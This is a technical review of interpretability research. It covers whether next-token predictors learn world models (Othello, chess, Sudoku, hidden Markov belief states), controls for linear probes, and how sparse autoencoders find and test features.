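*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests models by the continuations they allow, without using probes. Its compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two different orders of moves that lead to the same board, as a model that tracks the board should. Its distinction test checks whether the model separates continuations that are legal on one board from those legal on a different board. The study applied such tests to models of Othello and of routes on a map, and in one set of results no model scored above 0.35 on compression,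 even with only five sampled continuations. A single disagreement about a continuation counts as a complete failure, so a model can score poorly and still almost always pick a legal next move.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new information. If a model organises positions by their boards, its predictions about a new property should depend on the boards. The Othello models' predictions tended to depend on the set of legal next moves instead, so the models would treat two boards with the same legal moves as similar even if several squares had different owners. This makes sense because training scores only the next move, but it limits what the earlier results show. The model represents the board and uses it to predict the next move, but doesn't rely on it for everything a board could be used for.

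### Seven architectures, and chess

Nanda and colleagues reused Li and colleagues' weights, so the agreement between the two teams shows that different readings of one network match. It does not show whether another network would form the same board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all of the random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Versions pretrained on ordinary text generally did no better, and often did worse when trained on few games. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

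Yuan and Søgaard then fitted a linear map from one model's last-layer activations to another's. The mapped activations had cosine similarities between 0.69 and 0.97, which they take as strong support for a shared board representation. The similarities are suggestive, but the models were trained on only 20,000 random games and still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. They can hardly have represented the board accurately, so part of what they shared must have been something simpler, perhaps which squares were full. Two untrained networks given the same moves might also align to some degree, and the scores are hard to judge without that comparison.

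Chess experiments use data a little closer to ordinary text. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained a model to predict the next character in records of real games. Linear probes recovered the board position from the model's activations, and editing this internal representation changed the model's moves accordingly. The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps with prediction because weak and strong players make different moves. Adding a vector for high skill to the activations raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. Skill isn't part of the rules of chess or given in the tokens, so the model learned a property of the people who produced the text as well as the position on the board.

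### Sudoku: the wrong unit of analysis

In all these games, the natural thing to probe is a single square. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, used Sudoku, whose rules apply to groups of cells. Each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3-by-3 box of the 81-cell grid. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, with each token placing one digit in one cell. The network solved 97.5% of new puzzles completely.

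They then probed the activation at the point where the clues end and the solution begins, using three sets of labels.

| What the probes had to predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | about 80% |
| Could this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Is this digit present in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% |

For the second set, a cell counts as correct only if the probes get all nine digits right. For the third, a digit counts as correct only if the probes get all 27 rows, columns and boxes right.

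The first set of probes alone gives a blurred picture of the board. The angles between the probes in the second set give a better description. For a given digit, the probe vectors of two cells that share one row, column or box had a cosine of about 0.33. The cosine was about 0.65 for cells that share two of these, such as a row and a box, and close to zero for unrelated cells. These are almost exactly the values expected if each cell's vector is the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one for its row, one for its column and one for its box. Cells that share one of the three would then have a cosine of 1/3, and cells that share two would have a cosine of 2/3. The 729 cell vectors therefore look like combinations of a smaller set of vectors.

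Kniazev and Fijalkow's explanation is that a digit can go in an empty cell only if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box, so a probe can find the candidates by adding up three readings. The same readings don't determine what a cell contains, since a 5 may be present in the row, column and box of an empty cell. The number of dimensions may also matter, since the residual stream has 576, enough for 243 perpendicular directions but not for 729.

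The architecture could have produced some of this structure without training. Each digit occurs at most once in a row, so its presence there is a sum over nine possible clue tokens, and any network that mixes its clue vectors together might make part of that sum readable. The probes become near-perfect only at layer 4, which suggests that much of the structure came from training. A network with random weights would be the proper comparison.

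Once formed, the directions are unusually stable across layers. Probes fitted at any layer from 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly at the other three without retraining, while probes from the first three layers failed at later ones. The directions were also stable across the steps of a solution. Kniazev and Fijalkow took probes fitted at the end of the clues and measured how often a case where the digit is present scored higher than a case where it is absent, which doesn't depend on the probe's threshold. In layers 4 to 7 that figure stayed at 100% throughout. The probes' exact-match scores did fall steadily towards zero as the grid filled up, because the threshold no longer suited the grid. It had been fitted to a sparse grid, whereas on a nearly full one almost every digit is present almost everywhere.

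To test whether the network uses these directions, they took activations from 300 grids before and after the network placed its next digit. They copied the three components for the digit's presence in its row, column and box from the later activation into the earlier one. If the network uses these directions, it should then treat the digit as already placed and stop predicting it. The top prediction changed in about 99% of cases, and when they patched the middle layers, the new prediction was usually still a legal placement.

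The 99% figure is less informative than it seems, because patching at the earliest layer also changed 98.7% of top predictions, even though the representation hadn't formed yet according to the other tests. The drop in the original placement's score distinguishes the layers better. It was about 25 points at layer 4, compared with 9 to 15 points at the three earliest layers. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they tried only one kind of patch on one architecture.

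Better-controlled evidence in the study supports the same account. Some middle-layer attention heads concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the scores of digits already present there. When the team replaced the output of three of these heads with its average, the scores of illegal placements in each head's own region rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points, while those in a comparable region fell slightly. The team also found 91 neurons in the last layer that respond when a particular cell has only one candidate left, with at least one neuron for each of the 81 cells. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell, which is harmless because the right digit is already ahead of the other eight. On boards with two such cells, switching off the neuron for one cell cut the probability of its digit by 0.59 and hardly affected the other cell's score.

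The first labels tried for Othello and Sudoku were the ones a person would naturally choose, and they missed most of the structure. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has no orderly representation. In hindsight, the successful labels follow the rules of each task. Othello's rules stay the same if the two colours swap, and Sudoku's rules refer to a cell only as a member of its row, column and box. But trying many labels makes a successful probe weaker evidence too, because someone who tries enough of them will eventually find a set that fits. Tests that fix the answer in advance avoid this problem.

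### Belief states: a shape predicted before training

A hidden Markov process moves at random between a few states that nobody can observe, and each state tends to produce certain tokens. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state, but can assign a probability to each state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. Researchers who know the rules of the process can use Bayes' rule to calculate the belief state after any sequence of tokens before they train a network.

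Take a process called Mess3, which has three states and the tokens A, B and C. In one version, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. State 1 then produces A with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2, and states 2 and 3 favour B and C in the same way. Before any token, the belief state is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). If the first token is A, it becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The state may now move, which changes the probabilities to

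$$(0.48,\ 0.26,\ 0.26)$$

If the next token is B, one multiplies these by the chance of a B in each state, which gives (0.096, 0.156, 0.052), and divides by their sum:

$$(0.32,\ 0.51,\ 0.17)$$

Had the tokens come in the order B, A, the first two numbers would be the other way round. In general, if $\eta$ is the current belief state and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of producing token $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief state is

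$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator is simply the sum.

Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the belief state for every possible sequence of tokens produces a fractal, with smaller copies of the whole pattern inside each part. Researchers would be unlikely to find this shape by trying out labels.

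Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token in sequences from a version of Mess3 with longer-lasting states. They then fitted a linear regression from the network's final activation, which has 64 dimensions, to the correct belief state for each input. The projected activations reproduced the fractal in detail.

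A regression on 64 numbers might fit almost any data to a desired shape, so the team ran several controls. The fractal was missing early in training and emerged gradually. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs produced the same fractal on the remaining 80%. When the team shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which keeps the target shape but breaks its link to the sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

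Even so, the last activation of a good Mess3 predictor almost has to contain the belief state. In the version above, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in state 1, so one can calculate the belief state from the predictions alone. Beyond that, the regression on Mess3 mainly shows that the activation represents this information linearly.

A second process avoids this problem. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1, and then starts again. If an observer knows that a new group has just begun, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. A network could therefore predict the second bit without representing the first. Shai and colleagues found that the network kept such distinctions anyway. Distances between its representations closely matched the distances between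 the 36 possible belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), but not those between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

The team could read this representation linearly only from the combined activations of all the layers, not from the last layer or any other single layer. Combining the activations also gives the regression several times as many numbers to fit, which may explain some of the improvement. The task and the architecture apparently didn't force training to produce a linear form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

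Shai and colleagues didn't edit the belief states or show how the network updates them. The update is a puzzle, because Bayes' rule works one token at a time, each step starting from the previous result, while attention processes all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a transformer with one layer gets around this. Its attention part starts from the prior and adds a separate correction for every token $z_s$ up to the current position $d$:

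$$\text{prior} + \sum_{s \le d} \lambda^{d-s}\,\big(P(\text{state} \mid z_s) - \text{prior}\big)$$

Each token's correction doesn't depend on the other tokens, and it is multiplied by $\lambda$ for every step into the past. In the version of Mess3 above, $\lambda$ is 0.55. For the sequence A, B, the current token B contributes (−0.13, 0.27, −0.13), and A contributes 0.55 times (0.27, −0.13, −0.13). Adding these to the prior gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), which is close to the exact answer of (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The MLP then removes most of the remaining error.

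The trained network closely matched this account. After attention, its activations formed a fractal that differed from the final one and had the shape the formula predicts. The attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and decayed at the predicted rate. The vectors that attention added pointed towards the three corners of a triangle.

If the hidden state changes very often, $\lambda$ becomes negative and the corrections must alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. The theory therefore predicted that a network with a single head would struggle, and it did. A network with two heads used one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones. The formula fits closely when each state produces its own token (A for state 1, and so on) with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The fit gradually worsens outside that range, and Piotrowski and colleagues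 don't have a full description of what the MLP does. Still, few other results on transformers both show that a representation exists and explain why it has its particular shape.

### What carries over to ordinary text

These experiments refute the general claim that a network trained only to predict the next token can't learn more than surface statistics. One clear counterexample is enough, and the edited Othello boards provide one. The experiments also show that a network can represent a hidden property linearly without being trained to, and can use that representation when it makes predictions.

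These results don't show how much of a large language model is structured this way. In Othello, ownership of the discs affects nearly every prediction, and millions of games obey exactly the same rules. Most properties of text matter only occasionally, and its regularities have exceptions. Superposition theory suggests that a network will favour common and useful features, so a game should be close to the best case for this kind of structure. The best probe made over five times as many errors on the network trained on tournament games as on the one trained on random games, which hints at how quickly results get worse under less ideal conditions.

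The small size of these tasks also makes it hard to generalise from them to language models. The hidden Markov processes had between three and five states and at most three tokens, while a language model's vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens. A full belief state needs roughly one dimension for every possible state. Shai and colleagues point out that even a realistic board game would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network must compress. The Othello network does this by representing each square separately, which means it tracks 64 squares with three possible contents instead of a vast number of whole boards. Ordinary text has no such predefined parts, and it is an open question whether a language model divides its subject matter into parts that people would recognise.

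The evidence on stability is also limited. The Sudoku directions keep their meaning across layers and steps, but this has been shown in only one network. Outside a few small problems such as modular addition, most studies of this kind have examined either one trained network or several that differ in both architecture and starting weights.

The largest difference between Othello and ordinary text is in the labels researchers can get. They could correct their first guess about Othello because they had the rules and could compute other labels for every position. For ordinary text, they have to take labels from linguists, databases and human annotators, and a probe may do badly with those labels only because the network represents the same information in a different form.

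## Probing language models, with controls for the probe and for word statistics

To probe a language model on ordinary text, researchers choose a labelled property, such as a word's part of speech or a city's latitude. They usually fit a separate probe to each layer's activations and test it on items not used to fit it.

If the labels are categories, the probe is usually a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers for each category and picks the category with the highest sum. If they are quantities, it is usually a ridge regression. With the activations as the rows of a matrix $A$ and the true values in $Y$, the regression finds the weights $W$ that minimise

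$$\lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit chance patterns in its training items. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variance that the predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

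### Syntax trees and maps

In 2019, Hewitt and Manning probed for syntax trees, diagrams that link each word to the word it depends on. They looked for a linear map of the activations that would make the squared distance between two words match the number of steps between them in the tree. They found good maps for BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words, and for ELMo, a recurrent language model.

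Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) reported the best-known result about the world outside language in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, along with smaller places, artworks and news headlines, and fitted ridge regressions to the activation at the last token of each name. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, $R^2$ was 0.91 for the coordinates of places worldwide, 0.84 for year of death, and only 0.36 for places within New York City, most of which are obscure. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe never raised $R^2$ by more than 0.02.

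Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could score well even if the model had no coordinates of its own. If the model had only a yes/no feature for each country, the probe could add up these features, weighting each by its country's latitude, and so put every place at the centre of its country. The geography would then come from the probe's training labels. To test this, they fitted the probe with one country left out at a time. They measured the error for a place as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. They called this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own.

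*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later probed the same kind of data, the release dates of songs, films and books, without assuming that the model represents dates along a single line. It looked for several smooth functions of the date that can be read linearly from Llama-2-7B's activations. Together these functions trace a curve through activation space.

These findings and the models behind them are old. The scores have held up, but researchers have since debated how much of them to credit to the models.

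### Random labels as a test of the probe

Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. "Kitchen" might always be a past-tense verb. Nothing about how people use a word helps to predict its random tag, so the probe has to identify the word and remember the tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

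$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested several probes on ELMo's first layer, using 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real tags, but it could learn almost any set of labels. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on, a nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on made-up ones, in which each word always pointed to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, though it may not have done so on the real task, so one can't subtract the control score and credit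 the remainder to the model.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of preferring weak probes. They defined the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between the activation $R$ and the tag $T$, meaning how many bits of uncertainty about the tag the activation removes. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

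$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before probing, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss in bits. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view there is no reason to weaken it. They added that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

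Pimentel and colleagues accepted an awkward consequence of this argument. If every sentence produces different activations, one can in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so they contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about English rather than about the model. Activations can differ from the raw text only in how easily one can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues argued that the field needed to define "easily" properly.

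Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, supplied one. Imagine that two people have the same activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits 0.1% of the labels without any compression. Both people train the same probe on these, use it to compress the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

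$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_i(\text{block } i+1)$$

where $t_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $K$ is the number of possible labels and $p_i$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. With 45 tags, an uncompressed label costs about 5.5 bits. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and at 0.97 it costs 0.04 bits. The total is therefore small if the probe becomes accurate after few examples.

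Description length separated real tags from random ones when accuracy did not. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a large probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, but sending the labels took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. In the first contextual layer, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on the word vectors with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

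Accuracy on a control task also depends on the activations, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) trained probes to predict random tags from the activations of GPT-2 and of a copy with randomly reset weights. A nonlinear probe's accuracy fell from 69.6% on GPT-2 to 45.7% on the copy, and a linear probe's fell from 48.8% to 35.8%. A control task requires the probe to identify each word, which is easier from some activations than from others. Hewitt and Liang had noticed the same difference between layers. ELMo's second layer was slightly worse than the first on real tags, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4, perhaps because word identity is harder to read there. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable way to choose between probes for one set of activations, but a poor way to rank networks.

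### Static word vectors as a baseline

A selective probe may still score well because of word statistics, which static word vectors capture without a transformer. Texts about Norwegian towns mention fjords and kroner, so those towns will have similar vectors in any system that learns from neighbouring words. Pimentel and colleagues had already found that static vectors were a strong baseline for grammar. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, which fell to 0.39 given a static vector and 0.23 given BERT's activation. BERT did better than the static vectors in only five of eleven languages. For the type of grammatical link between a word and the word it depends on, which requires more context, BERT did better in all eleven, but by at most 12% of the original uncertainty.

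*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied the same baseline to Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, keeping their training and test split. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors, taken from three widely used collections with 300 numbers per word. Ridge regressions on these averages predicted the coordinates of places with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with 0.42 to 0.57. The published scores for the Llama-2 models are 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death, and Barenholtz reproduced those for the 7-billion-weight model almost exactly.

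He also checked which words have vectors similar to those of place names in each part of the world. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Names of southern places were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". Similarity to some of these words correlated with a place's latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of the words gives a coordinate.

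Averaging the word vectors in a name represents the named thing only crudely, since every place called Springfield gets the same vector. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. These vectors are learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it shares links with. The table compares the methods on test items that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector. These items are somewhat easier than the rest for every method.

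| Source of the vectors | Places, $R^2$ (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error | Year of death, $R^2$ | Year of death, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words in name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

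On $R^2$, the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, for places and Llama-2-7B for year of death. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison favours the vectors, because they are already matched to the entity the name refers to and because they come from Wikipedia, the source of the place data. They show that fixed associations can carry this much information once the referent is known. Pythia's median error for places is 1,192 km, about half that of the article vectors, so it must make a few very large mistakes, which lower $R^2$ sharply.

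### Sorting into groups and ordering within them

Barenholtz then examined where the language models' extra accuracy comes from. Predicting each place's position as the average for its country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so getting the country right is nearly enough for a high score. To measure accuracy within countries, he subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true positions and correlated the results. For Llama-2-7B the correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe, one of the static collections. For year of death within a century, no method exceeded 0.14. He concludes that the models' advantage lies mostly in placing places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations could also explain.

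The conclusion is better supported for places than for people. The standard deviation of the death dates in the dataset is roughly 450 years, while that of dates spread evenly over a century is about 29. Differences within centuries can therefore account for only about 0.4% of the variance, and any improvement in $R^2$ will appear as better sorting into centuries. A probe with a typical error of 80 or 90 years can't put people in order within a century, whether it reads an imprecise but continuous timeline or separate labels for periods.

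The activations for places contain more than country labels. When Barenholtz removed everything that country membership predicts linearly, $R^2$ fell to almost zero, but a new probe could still order places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama-2-7B. Removing what the static vectors add beyond country membership reduced these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. So the model represents some local geography, most of which can't be predicted linearly from the static vectors. This local geography has little effect on worldwide $R^2$ because most countries are small compared with the globe.

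Most of the score, however, seems to be shared with the static vectors. The static vectors linearly predict at most a third of the variance in Llama-2-7B's activations. Removing that part of the activations cut $R^2$ for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same share of the variance had almost no effect.

In a harder test that left out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the test places. When he left out whole periods of history instead, the static vectors also scored below zero, but Pythia-2.8B reached 0.11 and Llama-2-7B 0.19. These scores are low, but they suggest that the models have something like a timeline that the static vectors don't provide.

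### Pain and emotion

The same baseline applies to claims about inner states. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg derived a direction from 25 open models that separates sentences about pain ("The knife slices into my finger. I feel:") from controls about fear, sadness and neutral situations. On new sentences, the language models had an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pain sentence lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen control, so guessing gives 0.5. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with averaged static vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88, while a baseline that counts keywords had reached 0.73.

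The original study also argued that its direction was specific to pain because it overlapped little with the direction for fear, but the overlap depends on the comparison sentences. Tagliabue and colleagues' second version reports an average cosine of 0.12 when the pain direction is the difference from a mixture of controls that includes fear, and 0.58 when both directions are differences from neutral sentences. For GloVe vectors, the same change raises the cosine from 0.05 to 0.61. All 25 language models separated pain from intense positive experiences, while the static vectors did so only weakly, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71.

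For emotions, the claim came from Sofroniew and colleagues' 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters with a given emotion without naming it, so that the directions they derived would reflect the concept and not the word. They didn't release the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model under the same instructions. Averaged static vectors picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Directions built only from the emotion words' own vectors picked the right one for 28% to 33%. A story that can't use the word "grief" can still mention funerals and tears, so the ban doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary.

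Barenholtz claims that a decoding score can't by itself distinguish a model of the world or of emotions from word associations. He doesn't conclude that language models lack such models. His claim doesn't cover causal and behavioural evidence, including the Othello edits and experiments in which adding an emotion or pain direction changed a language model's behaviour. The largest transformer he tested has 7 billion weights, and larger ones may represent more than his results suggest.

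### Encoded and used

A model may encode a property that no static vector contains and still not use it in its predictions. To test this, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A probe could still read tense from one of the networks trained on this data with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data.

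The networks were recurrent or added up word vectors, so the numbers may not carry over to transformers. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When one network started with random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In another experiment, with artificial strings, Ravichander and colleagues randomly inserted a letter that had nothing to do with the task, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer dimensions kept less of this irrelevant information and did the task just as well.

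In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which properties BERT uses by removing them from its activations. They fitted a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict hidden words from its edited last-layer activations. Because any large deletion does some damage, they compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions. Without any deletion, BERT got 57% to 58% of the hidden words right.

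| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 84.4% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 90.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Type of syntactic link | 71.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

BERT's predictions clearly depend on part of speech. Without that information, BERT replaced words such as "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Its accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. The start of a phrase was about as easy to decode as part of speech, but removing that information made almost no difference. In a version of the test where BERT could see the word it had to predict, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation across six properties between how well a probe could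 read a property and how much removing it hurt BERT's predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but enough to show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property. Removing phrase boundaries did more harm in the middle of the network than at the end, so use also depends on the layer.

The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. The procedure deleted so many directions for syntactic links that nothing useful was left, and random deletion did just as much damage. Even for the 12 parts of speech, it deleted 240 directions, some of which surely carried other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends two more precise methods. Mean projection removes only one direction per class, the difference between the average activation for that class and the average for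 the rest. LEACE provably removes all linearly readable information about the property. Neither method removes nonlinear traces, which later layers might use to rebuild the property.

Gurnee and Tegmark also made a small intervention on the representation of time. They found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose weights point in nearly the same direction as their probe and whose activity correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They gave the model sentences about a famous song, film and book that ended in "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron's activity at a range of values. In all three cases, this could change the decade the model predicted. Static vectors can't account for this effect, but the experiment only shows that the model uses one neuron in one kind of sentence. The model could have produced the effect without a timeline that covers all 37,539 historical figures.

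## Finding features without labels: sparse autoencoders and their tests

A probe can find only properties that somebody has thought to label, and the first labels researchers tried on Othello and Sudoku were the wrong ones. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It takes many activations from one layer and searches for a set of directions such that each activation can be rebuilt from just a few of them. If an activation is a sum of a few features from a large stock, as superposition theory assumes, these directions should be the features.

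### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts, which training adjusts while the language model itself stays fixed. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of the activation:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each number in $f$ is the activity of one latent, the basic unit of an SAE. The encoder determines which inputs make a latent active. The decoder multiplies each latent's activity by a fixed vector, one column of $W_d$, and adds up the results. These columns are the dictionary. The encoder works the same way as the output step of the toy model that recovered five features from two numbers.

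Because the dictionary contains more directions than the space has dimensions, countless combinations of latents could rebuild the same activation. Training therefore minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over all the activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the latents, which favours reconstructions that use few of them. $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Dictionary vectors have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the vectors longer and the activities smaller, without making the latents any sparser.

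The penalty also makes every latent's value too low. If an activation is exactly one dictionary vector, the loss is $(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latent's value is 0.9 instead of 1. The TopK variant drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest latent values and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

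### Two ways of scoring the result

Explained variance measures how well an SAE rebuilds activations, just as $R^2$ measures how well a probe predicts its labels:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

This score doesn't depend on whether anyone can make sense of the latents.

An automatic interpretability score measures how well a written explanation predicts a latent's activity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. They recorded a latent's activity on 50,000 fragments of web text and showed GPT-4 five of the fragments where it was most active. GPT-4 wrote an explanation, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then used only the explanation to predict the latent's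 activity, token by token, on five other fragments where the latent was highly active and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Other studies score only yes-or-no predictions of whether the latent is active in a passage. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gets 0.5 instead of 0, and the two kinds of score aren't comparable. Both also depend on how good the explanation is. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that picked out Italian places almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A high score also can't show that a latent tracks content, since latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to explain.

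### What SAEs found in a one-layer transformer

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion activations of those neurons and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

One latent was active on Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. The figure was 98% where the latent was strongly active and 25% where it was barely active. The latent was inactive on some Arabic, including the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different latent was active. The neuron whose activity best matched the first latent's responded to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic was a small part, so someone looking at neurons one by one would probably never have noticed that the network distinguished Arabic.

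To check whether the network used the latent, the team subtracted its contribution from the activations, which made Arabic tokens less probable. They also fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the network continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and its output changed to fit the latent's description. The SAE's training doesn't use any information about what later parts of the network do with an activation, so it can't have produced these effects. These effects are the study's best evidence that the latents reflect the network as well as the text.

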